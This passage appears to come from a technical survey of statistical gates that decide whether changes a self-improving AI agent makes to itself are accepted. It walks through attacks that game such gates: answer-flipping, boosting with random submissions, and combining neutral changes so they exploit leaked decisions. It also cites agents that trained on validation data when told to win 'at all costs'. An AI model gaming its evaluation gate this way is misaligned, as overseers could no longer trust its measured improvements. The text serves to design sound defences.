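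*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several gates on agents that rewrite their own harnesses. Its method, TRUST, adapts e-LORD and lets a language model decide which candidates get a larger share of the error budget. If the model chooses poorly, it can waste the budget, but the guarantee still holds because the gate sets the level for each test before running it. The researchers ran each gate five times, for 30 rounds each time, on every combination of two models and three benchmarks (two for reading comprehension and one for programming). The table gives averages over the six combinations, measured on held-out test questions.

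| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE (5% for each test) | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM with a Bernstein test | 0 | none accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

Together, the two SGM gates accepted three changes in 60 runs. Gao and colleagues attribute this to run-level control, but the choice of test probably matters more. A Hoeffding test assumes only that each score difference lies between −1 and 1, so it must allow for far more noise than is usually present. With all 200 validation examples, it requires an observed gain of 17 points at the 5% level, even before the error budget is divided. Dividing the 5% among 30 rounds raises the requirement to 25 points. At the same divided level, the sign test requires a gain of only 11 points on pass-or-fail tasks where the versions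 differ on a quarter of the questions.

TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations. Controlling the false discovery rate may not be the reason, because TRUST's test is also easier to pass. A candidate only has to be shown to be less than ten points *worse* than the incumbent. The formal guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more. The measured errors were much rarer than that, and rarer still under PACE, which has no guarantee for the run as a whole.

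ZayxShawn tried an online false discovery method in place of PACE's separate tests and dropped it. At an error level of 1%, the method missed the one large improvement that PACE found. ZayxShawn concludes from this that a correction across rounds is unnecessary. That holds for those short runs, where a gate had few chances to err, but it wouldn't hold for a run that tests thousands of useless changes, each at a 5% error level, and can't undo the ones that pass.

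## What happens when the same benchmark is used again and again

Reusing test questions can raise a test's error rate even when the answers stay secret, because each reported score reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose a test has 40 yes/no questions. The proposer can read the questions but not the correct answers, and it receives its total score after each submission. Its first attempt gets 20 right. It then flips its answer to question 1 and submits again. If the score rises to 21, the new answer is correct, and if it drops to 19, the old one was. Repeating this for every question takes 40 flips and gives the proposer all the correct answers. It can then score 100% without having become any better at questions of this kind. If the gate reports results question by question, a single submission reveals all the answers.

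Few proposers would do this on purpose, but an agent that edits its prompt, sees the score rise and builds on the edit does a weaker version of it. *Adaptive data analysis*, the field that studies the problem, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The paper's evidence included contests on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a fixed test set while the contest runs. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on data that nobody has used before. This often showed that entries had *overfitted* the reused set, meaning they fitted its examples better than they fitted new ones.

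### Winning with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a *boosting attack* that raises a score without any skill at the task. They ran it against a leaderboard that scores 4,000 yes/no labels. With 1,000 submissions, the steps and the expected numbers are these:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better, which is about half of them. Because they were picked for their luck, they average 50.6%.
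3. For each question, take the majority answer among the 500 or so lists kept, and submit the result.

On any one question, an average of about 253 of the 500 kept lists are right, though the count typically varies by 11 through chance. The final list uses the majority answer to each question, and this small lead over half is enough for it to score about 61% on the leaderboard, compared with about 50% on new questions.

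| Random lists submitted | Expected score of the luckiest single list | Expected score of the majority vote | True performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The majority vote's false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n) while it is small, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. Quadrupling the submissions therefore doubles the gain. The score of the luckiest single list hardly rises after the first few hundred submissions. On a test of 40 questions, 100 submissions would raise the majority vote's score to about 80%.

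Coarser scores offer little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain still grows like √(k/n) when each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 labels. In their simulation, they also mixed the 4,000 labels with 8,000 others so the attacker didn't know which counted. The attacker's final list did well on the 4,000 and no better than chance on the rest.

### How many questions a reused test needs

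Now suppose that someone writes down all k candidates before anybody looks at the test. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that one candidate's score is more than ε away from its true performance, and the union bound extends this to all of them:

chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Keeping every score within five points of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 740 questions for one candidate, 2,100 for 1,000 candidates and 3,500 for a million. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so large batches of fixed candidates need relatively few extra questions.

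Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly once earlier scores have influenced a candidate, because the candidate then depends on the sample. If the gate keeps reporting plain scores, the number of test questions needed can grow in proportion to k, the number of submissions. Limiting the boosting attack's false gain to five points takes about 20 questions per submission, or 20,000 questions for 1,000 submissions.

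A gate can do better by adding a little random noise to each answer, which masks the quirks of individual questions. The number of questions needed then grows with √k. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) shows that this is roughly the limit. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can use a sample of size n to give valid answers to more than about n² adaptively chosen queries. Going from 1,000 queries to 100,000 therefore multiplies the sample needed by about ten. For fixed candidates at the five-point accuracy above, the same increase adds only about 920 questions.

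### The Ladder

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* leaderboard is built on this idea. If a submission beats the best score so far by at least a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

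With a margin of five points, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. The timing of those improvements and the new scores determine everything the participant learned from the test. For a given participant, each possible history leads to one next candidate. Someone could therefore, in principle, list every possible candidate in advance, so the calculation for fixed candidates applies again. The list is enormous, but the logarithm of its length grows only with log k, and so does the number of questions the Ladder needs at a fixed accuracy.

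Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work this out for a stricter gate that reports only "improved" or "not improved". If the first of 50 submissions counts as an improvement and so do six later ones, there are about 14 million possible histories of results. On 5,000 test examples, the margin of error widens from 2.4 points at the first submission to 4.7 points at the seventh improvement. If the gate had shown exact scores, there could have been up to 5,001^49 histories, and the same calculation would allow an error of about 20 points.

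The boosting attack fails against the Ladder because random lists seldom beat the best score so far. In a series of 1,000, only seven or eight would do so even if no margin were required, and a majority vote over so few lists gains little. Blum and Hardt found that the remaining bias was no larger than what the best random list gained by luck. Honest participants lost very little. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, the rankings hardly changed.

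This protection has gaps. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the sample size the Ladder needs is proportional to the number of accounts one participant holds. A developer who runs 20 searches against the same test and pools what they learn is in the same position as a participant with 20 accounts. The Ladder also guarantees only the best score on display, so a gate needs another method to make its individual decisions valid. Sun and colleagues do this by counting histories under *decision-only feedback*, which tells the proposer only whether a candidate was accepted.

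### Several criteria instead of one

Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary reuse often does little harm because researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show how much this depends on there being a single best.

Suppose three models arrive in order, with error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, then 40% and 40%, then 90% and 10%. For users who weight the tasks equally, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 40% against 50%. For users who care only about the second task, the third model beats both. Each new model sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves all these users has to be updated every time.

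Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of successive records, each by a clear margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. The theorem doesn't specify the rate, but if the number doubled with each criterion, ten criteria would allow about 1,000 records. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, each of the k submissions can be a record for somebody, and the sample needed again grows with √k. For any fixed number of criteria, the sample needed still grows only with log k, but the multiplier may be very large. Announcing only which model is best, without scores, doesn't avoid the √k growth.

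The penalty comes from the number of different comparisons users can make. A gate that always combines its criteria with the same weights is a single-score leaderboard, however many criteria it uses. If users can rank models on any single criterion but not on combinations of criteria, the √k penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

This is in tension with the earlier advice to check each group of tasks separately, because if the gate reports the result for each group, the proposer has more information to overfit to.

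Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on four real benchmarks for language models. Random answers would be useless on most such questions, so each of their submissions was a *router*, a rule that sends every prompt to one of two existing models. The attack went as follows:

1. On separate calibration questions, pick two models that make different mistakes.
2. Submit thousands of routers that choose between the two models at random, prompt by prompt.
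3. Use the leaderboard's feedback to pick out the routers that did well.
4. Build a final router that sends each prompt to the model that most of those routers chose.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With *scalar* feedback, the leaderboard shows a router's overall score only if it is a new record. With *Pareto* feedback, it shows a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The score gap in the table is the largest difference during a trial between the best displayed score and the best true score on held-out questions. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first among the benchmark's genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

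| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The percentages come from 250 trials per benchmark. The gaps are 90th percentiles, so one trial in ten had a larger gap. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

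Scalar feedback produced fewer false winners than Pareto feedback, but still produced them often. Unlike the Ladder, it displayed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with scalar feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also hid some real improvements.

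These were deliberate attacks with 32,768 submissions each (2,048 on LiveBench), and the benchmarks had only five to ten criteria. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how closely ordinary development resembles these attacks.

### The record of ordinary reuse

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had had the most opportunity to fit the old test sets. Instead, models with higher old scores tended to lose less, since each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra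 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest new images.

Kaggle allows a cleaner check because it splits each test set at random into a public part, which teams see their scores on, and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 contests. It found little overfitting, despite the early reports of it on Kaggle. Even among the top entries, the effect on accuracy was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions included a contest with a public test set of 90 examples and another whose 4,000 or so test examples came from only seven people.

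Several things kept the damage small. The most popular accuracy contest had about 35,000 submissions, but its public test set had 249,000 examples. At that ratio, even the boosting attack on yes/no labels would gain only about eight points. Models trained on the same benchmark also tend to make the same predictions, so fewer distinct models could score well by luck. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that test sets with many categories are harder to overfit.

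More recent experiments measure the effect of tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of tuning runs, choosing settings by their validation score did no measurable harm to test performance. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning on the test set itself, which breaks the textbook rule. This inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of models barely changed. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on the test set gave no advantage, nearly always because tuning on the validation set had led to the same settings.

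Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to treat the practice as normal and report it openly. But their experiment only weakly supports reusing a test in a self-modifying system, because each run drew 30 settings at random and no setting depended on an earlier score. The experiment measured the effect of luck when picking the best of 30 settings, which occurs even when the test isn't reused adaptively.

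### When agents do the searching

Bertran and colleagues let scores shape later attempts. Their agents, instances of Claude Opus, spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on eight datasets. After each round, the agent saw its score on a validation set of at least 5,000 examples, but never the examples. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on held-out data throughout.

To find out why, the researchers measured how much information the agents had taken from the validation set. Whenever an agent reached a new best score, another model summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the first agent's model from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score or beat it. With an empty summary, the fresh agent only matched the first round's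 performance, so the summaries did carry the improvement. In a separate experiment, agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents shown full scores.

A 32-token summary can specify the kind of network and training schedule to use, but it is too short to identify which of 5,000 images have unusual labels. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses similar reasoning to estimate overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert who has never seen the test set rebuild the model. The guarantee is loose, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the formula for 32-token summaries still allows an error of about 20 points. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the good agreement observed between these agents' validation and held-out scores.

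The same agents overfitted readily under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation examples, told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", and on several tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a summary, this time of 128 tokens. Failure to reproduce the score flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and also flagged six of the other 64, so it is a useful sign of overfitting, though checking for it requires an extra training run.

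The evidence on harness changes is less reassuring. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rewrites a harness after reading analyses of past attempts and their test results. They used three models and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When they used the same tasks for the search and the scoring, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, ten for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the average stayed at 63.2%.

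Wang and colleagues call this severe overfitting, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. There was only a gain of about two points to lose, and with 34 tasks run twice, a single success changes one model's score by 1.5 points. The result is consistent with either a small real improvement or none.

Their comparison with repeated attempts is stronger evidence that benchmark gains can mislead. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks, while five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%. Reporting only the rise from 67.6% to 79.0% would credit the new harnesses with a gain that repeated attempts produce without them.

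Evolved harnesses sometimes work on new tasks. The one in the Google experiment did, but its starting version left far more room for improvement. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) reports scores of 0.98 and 1.00 on unseen tasks from two easy puzzle suites, though these are the best test scores reached, so selection may have inflated them. Wang and colleagues themselves found large gains on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, rewriting the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted its harness to each game separately and was scored on that same game, so the goal was to fit the particular task.

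### Why some reuse is harmless

The amount of feedback per test question explains much of the contrast. The Kaggle contest with 35,000 submissions had about seven public examples for every score. SICA had about three questions per score, and its agent could also read the result on each question. Scores on small tests are noisy, so a search can find more changes that score well by luck, and question-by-question results show exactly where to find those gains.

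It also matters what a change can store. Self-modifying agents edit prompts, memory files and code, all of which can hold the answer to a particular test question. A learning rate can't, because it acts on every example at once. Bertran and colleagues' agents could write any code, but they couldn't see the validation examples, so they had no details of those examples to put in it.

The proposer's aim also matters. Random routers and instructions to win at all costs produced large false gains, while agents told to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide did not. A system under strong pressure to raise one number may drift from trying a range of approaches towards trying to win at all costs, even if no one asks it to.

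Even the mild overfitting in the reassuring studies can make a gate unreliable. A score inflated by one point does no harm when the models on a leaderboard are five points apart. But late in a run, the changes being tested are worth a point or less, so an error of that size can determine whether a change passes. Sun and colleagues ran 200-round searches that reused one set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, far more than most agent benchmarks have. Under the worst of the gates they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes were false.

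## Reusing a benchmark with a guarantee

A gate can use one test set many times and still guarantee its decisions if it limits what the proposer learns from each result. It can add random noise to the scores, or it can report only "accepted" or "rejected", which lets a designer count every path the proposer might take.

### Adding noise to the scores

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, also known as the reusable holdout. The proposer may study a training set freely but never sees the holdout set. For each candidate, the algorithm works like this:

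1. It computes the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training score. The proposer could have calculated that number alone, so it learns very little about the holdout set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

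A proposer that overfits the training set uses up the budget quickly, because its candidates keep scoring higher there than on the holdout set.

The technique comes from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the members are the test questions. The noise must be smaller than the gains the gate must detect, which requires many questions. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) consider the test sets required for a theoretical guarantee too large for many applications.

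### Counting the paths

They use decision-only feedback instead. The proposer's first candidate doesn't depend on the test set. Its second depends only on whether the gate accepted the first, so there are two possible second candidates and four possible third ones. Over T tests there are 2^T − 1 possible candidates in total. As with the Ladder, the whole list is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, which only determine the path the proposer takes through it. If every candidate on the list has a share of the error budget, the run-level guarantee holds for any path.

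With 15 tests there are 32,767 possible candidates, so dividing a 10% error budget equally would leave 0.0003% for each. Feng and colleagues instead recycle the budget. When the gate accepts a candidate, that candidate's share passes to the ones that could follow it. This is safe because testing a real improvement can't produce a false acceptance. And if the accepted candidate was not an improvement, the run already contains an error, so further errors don't change the chance that it contains at least one. Restarting the whole budget, by contrast, would also restore the shares used on rejected candidates.

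They also use the similarity between successive versions of a model. If the gate has just rejected a candidate, a near copy will probably fail on the same data too, so testing it adds little risk. One of their procedures, fsSRGP, relaxes the threshold according to how strongly the candidates since the last acceptance are correlated. Another, presSRGP, requires the developer to specify an update plan in advance, such as retraining on all data collected so far. The gate evaluates the planned models but never reports the results. If the real candidates stay close to the planned models, the correction is closer to one for 15 candidates than to one for 32,767.

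In a simulation of ordinary development, a developer kept retraining a model on new data and submitted up to 15 versions to a gate with 800 test cases. The gate with equal shares approved two versions on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, fsSRGP to 5 and presSRGP to 5.5, so most of the benefit came from recycling. The ranking was the same, but the differences were smaller, for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, tested on 500 reused admissions.

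A second simulation tested the error control. The starting model was already the best possible, and the developer tried to overfit 100 test cases by nudging irrelevant coefficients and continuing in any direction that the gate approved. A gate that tested each of 50 changes at the 10% level approved at least one bad change in 75% of runs. By the end, it had certified an improvement of at least 0.02 in the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), when the AUC had fallen by 0.025. The other gates all kept the error rate within 10%. But fifty tests at the 10% level would produce many errors even without adaptive reuse, so the 75% doesn't show how much damage the reuse did.

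### REUSE

Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to self-modifying systems in a gate called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It makes two assumptions:

- The evaluation set is a random sample from the population of tasks, independent of the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices.
- Past decisions are the only information from the evaluation set that reaches the proposer.

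The proposer may do anything it likes with the development data. In each round, REUSE takes these steps:

1. The proposer writes K candidates.
2. The gate runs each candidate on the whole evaluation set and counts its wins and losses against the incumbent.
3. A candidate passes if its sign-test p-value is no more than half of an error level δ_{t,p}. Here t is the number of the round and p is the number of earlier acceptances.
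4. If several candidates pass, the gate accepts the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The gate uses the other half of the level to calculate a lower bound on the accepted candidate's true gain. It adds this to a running total, which it keeps from the proposer.
6. The proposer learns which candidate the gate accepted, if any.

With a total error budget of α, the level is:

δ_{t,p} = α × w_t × v_p / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

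The weight w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] divides the budget among rounds, following the open-ended schedule described earlier. The weight v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divides each round's share among the possible numbers of acceptances. Each set of weights adds up to one. The denominator counts the possible comparisons in round t after p acceptances. Those acceptances could have occurred in C(t − 1, p) different sets of earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history leads to K new candidates, which adds another factor of K.

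The proof starts by holding everything fixed except the evaluation set. Each possible history determines an incumbent and K candidates independently of the evaluation data, so each comparison is an ordinary test with an error probability of at most δ_{t,p}. For given t and p, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1) comparisons, and their error levels add up to α × w_t × v_p. These totals sum to at most α over all t and p, so by the union bound, the chance that any of the comparisons goes wrong is at most α. The comparisons that take place are among them, so with probability at least 1 − α every accepted change is a real improvement.

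Suppose the system is at round 50 and has accepted three changes, with K = 1 and α = 5%. There are C(49, 3) = 18,424 possible histories, and the level is 0.05 / (2,550 × 20 × 18,424), or about 5 × 10^−11. This sounds prohibitive, but the gain needed grows only with the square root of the level's logarithm. If the two versions disagree on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about:

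√[2d × ln(2/δ_{t,p}) / n]

The table gives this gain at round 50 when the versions disagree on 10% of tasks.

| Situation at round 50 | Error level | 10,000 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No acceptances, K = 1 | 1 × 10^−5 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 acceptances, K = 1 | 5 × 10^−11 | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 acceptances, K = 8 | 1 × 10^−14 | 2.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 acceptances, K = 1 | 2 × 10^−17 | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

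A candidate with a true gain of exactly this size passes about two times in three. To have a 90% chance of passing in the three-acceptance case with K = 1, a candidate needs a true gain of about 2.5 points with 10,000 tasks, or about 5.5 points with 2,000.

Fresh data would allow a lower threshold. With 10,000 new tasks for every test and the shared budget described earlier, a candidate at test 50 would have to win 566 of the 1,000 tasks on which the versions differ, a lead of 1.3 points. Under REUSE it has to win 604, a lead of 2.1 points. But 50 tests with fresh data would take 500,000 tasks. When data are scarce, reusing the whole set is much better than splitting it. If a designer split the 10,000 tasks into 50 batches of 200, the versions would differ on only about 20 tasks per batch, and the candidate would have to win all 20.

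### Why the threshold has to rise

Withholding the scores isn't enough, because the decisions also carry information. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that exploits this by pairing a small real improvement with a neutral change, one that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. It adjusts the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the neutral change happens to do well on this evaluation set. Each acceptance therefore identifies such a change, and the proposer then combines these changes into a candidate with no real gain.

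If each of 25 neutral changes is one standard error ahead by luck, the combination is five standard errors ahead. A gate whose threshold ignores the number of past acceptances will accept it. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of gates with fixed threshold schedules, the evidence required must grow with the number of acceptances at nearly the rate REUSE uses. Their construction relies on partial-credit scores, so the proof doesn't cover every pass-or-fail test.

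### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight new configurations of a standard machine-learning pipeline, changing at most two settings at a time. The model had access to results on 20,000 development examples. The evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers measured the true gains on an audit set of 50,000 examples and ran each rule 30 times at each evaluation-set size.

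Five of the eight rules accept the top-scoring candidate whenever it beats the incumbent. They differ in which past versions the proposer sees or edits. "Elite" and "Niche-elite" start from one of several high-scoring versions. The PACE-style rule runs an ordinary paired test at the 5% level on every candidate. The Bonferroni rule splits that 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests. Only REUSE hides the evaluation scores from the proposer. In the table, the *optimism gap* is the final gain on the reused set minus the gain on the audit set. Gains and gaps are in percentage points.

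| Rule | 2,000 examples: false acceptances | Final gain | Optimism gap | 10,000 examples: false acceptances | Final gain | Optimism gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| SICA-style | 72 of 370 | 6.36 | 0.34 | 62 of 376 | 6.56 | 0.14 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine-style | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 0.06 | 18 of 217 | 4.03 | 0.01 |
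| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 | 0.16 |
| Niche-elite | 71 of 370 | 6.46 | 0.40 | 44 of 373 | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

REUSE made no false acceptances and finished level with the best-of-eight rule, which made 146, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm here. The worst of the 146 lowered the score by 0.89 points, and later changes made up the loss.

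With 2,000 examples, REUSE also gained three times as much as the Bonferroni rule, which is surprising because its gate has to correct for all those histories. According to the appendix, this is because REUSE doesn't submit a candidate to the evaluation set every round. It builds up a draft on the development data, and a change has to look better there at about the 5% level before it can reach the evaluation set. In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE used the evaluation set an average of only 4.3 times per run. Only those uses count as rounds in the formula, and K is 1 because REUSE has already picked a single candidate using the development data.

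REUSE's error levels were therefore mostly looser than the Bonferroni rule's. Its first test used a level of 0.6%, while every Bonferroni test used 0.003%. If every submission passes, the next three tests use 0.07%, 0.02% and 0.006%, and only the fifth is slightly stricter than Bonferroni. A draft can also combine several small improvements into one that is easier to detect. With 2,000 examples, the average accepted change added 2.2 points under REUSE and 1.9 under Bonferroni.

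I don't think this is a fair comparison of the two gates. The Bonferroni rule had to test up to eight candidates in every round, with no screening, while REUSE first filtered its candidates on a development set up to ten times the size of the evaluation set. The searches also differed. Six of REUSE's 60 runs ended with gains of 9 to 11 points, but none of the 420 runs under the other rules gained more than 7.44. A stricter gate is unlikely to have caused these larger gains, and building up drafts is a more likely cause. Without its four exceptional runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE's average gain at that size would have been about 6.5 points.

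Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tests one candidate in every round. It made no false acceptances either, but in 30 runs it accepted only 30 changes with 2,000 examples and 100 with 10,000, compared with 38 and 194 under Bonferroni. This gives a better idea of how many acceptances are lost by correcting for histories. A fairer test of the full method would give the Bonferroni rule the same drafts and the same small number of submissions. I expect Bonferroni would then do about as well as the full method.

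The experiment also doesn't show that the correction was needed. The Bonferroni rule made no false acceptances in 60 runs, even though it has no guarantee against adaptive reuse and its proposer was given every evaluation score. Ordinary paired tests at 5% had already removed most of the errors. The correction protects against a proposer that uses feedback better than this small model did.

The final test on the evaluation set did matter when the screening was weak. In another ten runs, the researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and submitted any draft that scored even slightly better on it to the final test. REUSE accepted 47 changes, all real improvements, and rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the incumbent. Without the final test, the same procedure falsely accepted six changes.

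### Certifying the total gain

REUSE can also give a lower bound on how much a system has improved since the start. Adding up the lower bounds for each accepted change certified an average gain of 0.92 points with 2,000 examples and 2.67 with 10,000, although the true gains were about seven points. Comparing the final system directly with the original, using a separate 5% error budget, certified 3.10 and 5.33 points. These figures are higher because the direct comparison subtracts a margin for error only once, rather than once for every accepted change.

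A designer who cares only about overall progress could skip the test on each change. Bertran and colleagues accepted every improvement in the validation score, told their agents only "improved" or "not improved", and computed confidence intervals for each new best score. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the 95% intervals on five classification tasks extended 0.6 to 2.5 points on either side of the score. If the intervals for an early and a late version don't overlap, the progress between them is real, though some of the accepted changes may not have been real improvements.

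### What breaks the guarantee

The count of histories is correct only if nothing else about the evaluation set reaches the proposer. Suppose a designer plans to release one exact score on 10,000 tasks. There are 10,001 possible scores, so dividing every later error level by 10,001 preserves the guarantee. In the round-50 example, this raises the smallest detectable gain only from 2.2 to 2.6 points. If the score leaks by accident, the error levels haven't been reduced to allow for it, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same correction is impractical for question-by-question results, even if their release is planned, because there are 2^10,000 possible sets of them and no candidate could pass a test at an error level divided by that number.

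Scores can also leak outside the official feedback, through a log file, an error message, or an engineer who reads the results and then rewrites the proposer's instructions. If a second search on the same evaluation set builds on what the first one found, it has to continue the first search's count of rounds and acceptances rather than start a new one.

Telling an agent not to look at the validation examples is weak protection. Bertran and colleagues kept the examples out of the agents' workspace and let the agents reach them only through a program that returned the permitted feedback. Hiding the scores didn't hurt their agents' results.

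Benchmark questions that were in a language model's training data are harder to deal with. Bertran and colleagues point out that such a model has information that didn't come through the restricted feedback. For tasks such as ImageNet, they made the agents train image models from scratch, but they couldn't rule out that the agents themselves remembered something useful. They suggest collecting test data after the model's training ends. In a self-modifying agent, the incumbent and the candidate usually run on the same model, so what it remembers may help both equally and leave the comparison unaffected. But a new prompt that makes the model better at recalling published solutions would score higher on the benchmark without being better at new tasks, and REUSE would accept it.

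A designer who can't hide the scores can only assume a limit on how much they help the proposer. TRUST, the gate from Gao and colleagues, draws its validation questions from a reused pool and requires more evidence when a question is likely to have appeared before. The size of this correction depends on a number β, which the researchers set at 0.01. On their scale, that allows for reuse inflating a candidate's measured advantage by up to two percentage points. The guarantee fails if the true inflation is larger, and the researchers have no method for estimating β from the data. In five runs per setting on one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that were not improvements fell from 23% with no correction to 10% at β = 0.01 and zero at β = 0.03. These runs used a pool of 200 questions and 30 rounds, and a proposer that learned more from each result could need a much larger β.

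## Testing for rare and hidden harms

All the guarantees so far concern a declared score. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, the rare outcomes that are far worse than an ordinary failure. Suppose the incumbent solves 70% of tasks and a candidate solves 75%, but the candidate also deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 400 tasks has a 4% chance of including a deletion, which would lower the score by a quarter of a percentage point, the same as any other failed task. The gate would probably accept the candidate, and that would be correct by the declared score. But over 10,000 tasks, the candidate solves 500 more than the incumbent and deletes one user's files, so the change does more harm than good if that loss is worse than 500 failed tasks.

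### Agents that improved and became less safe

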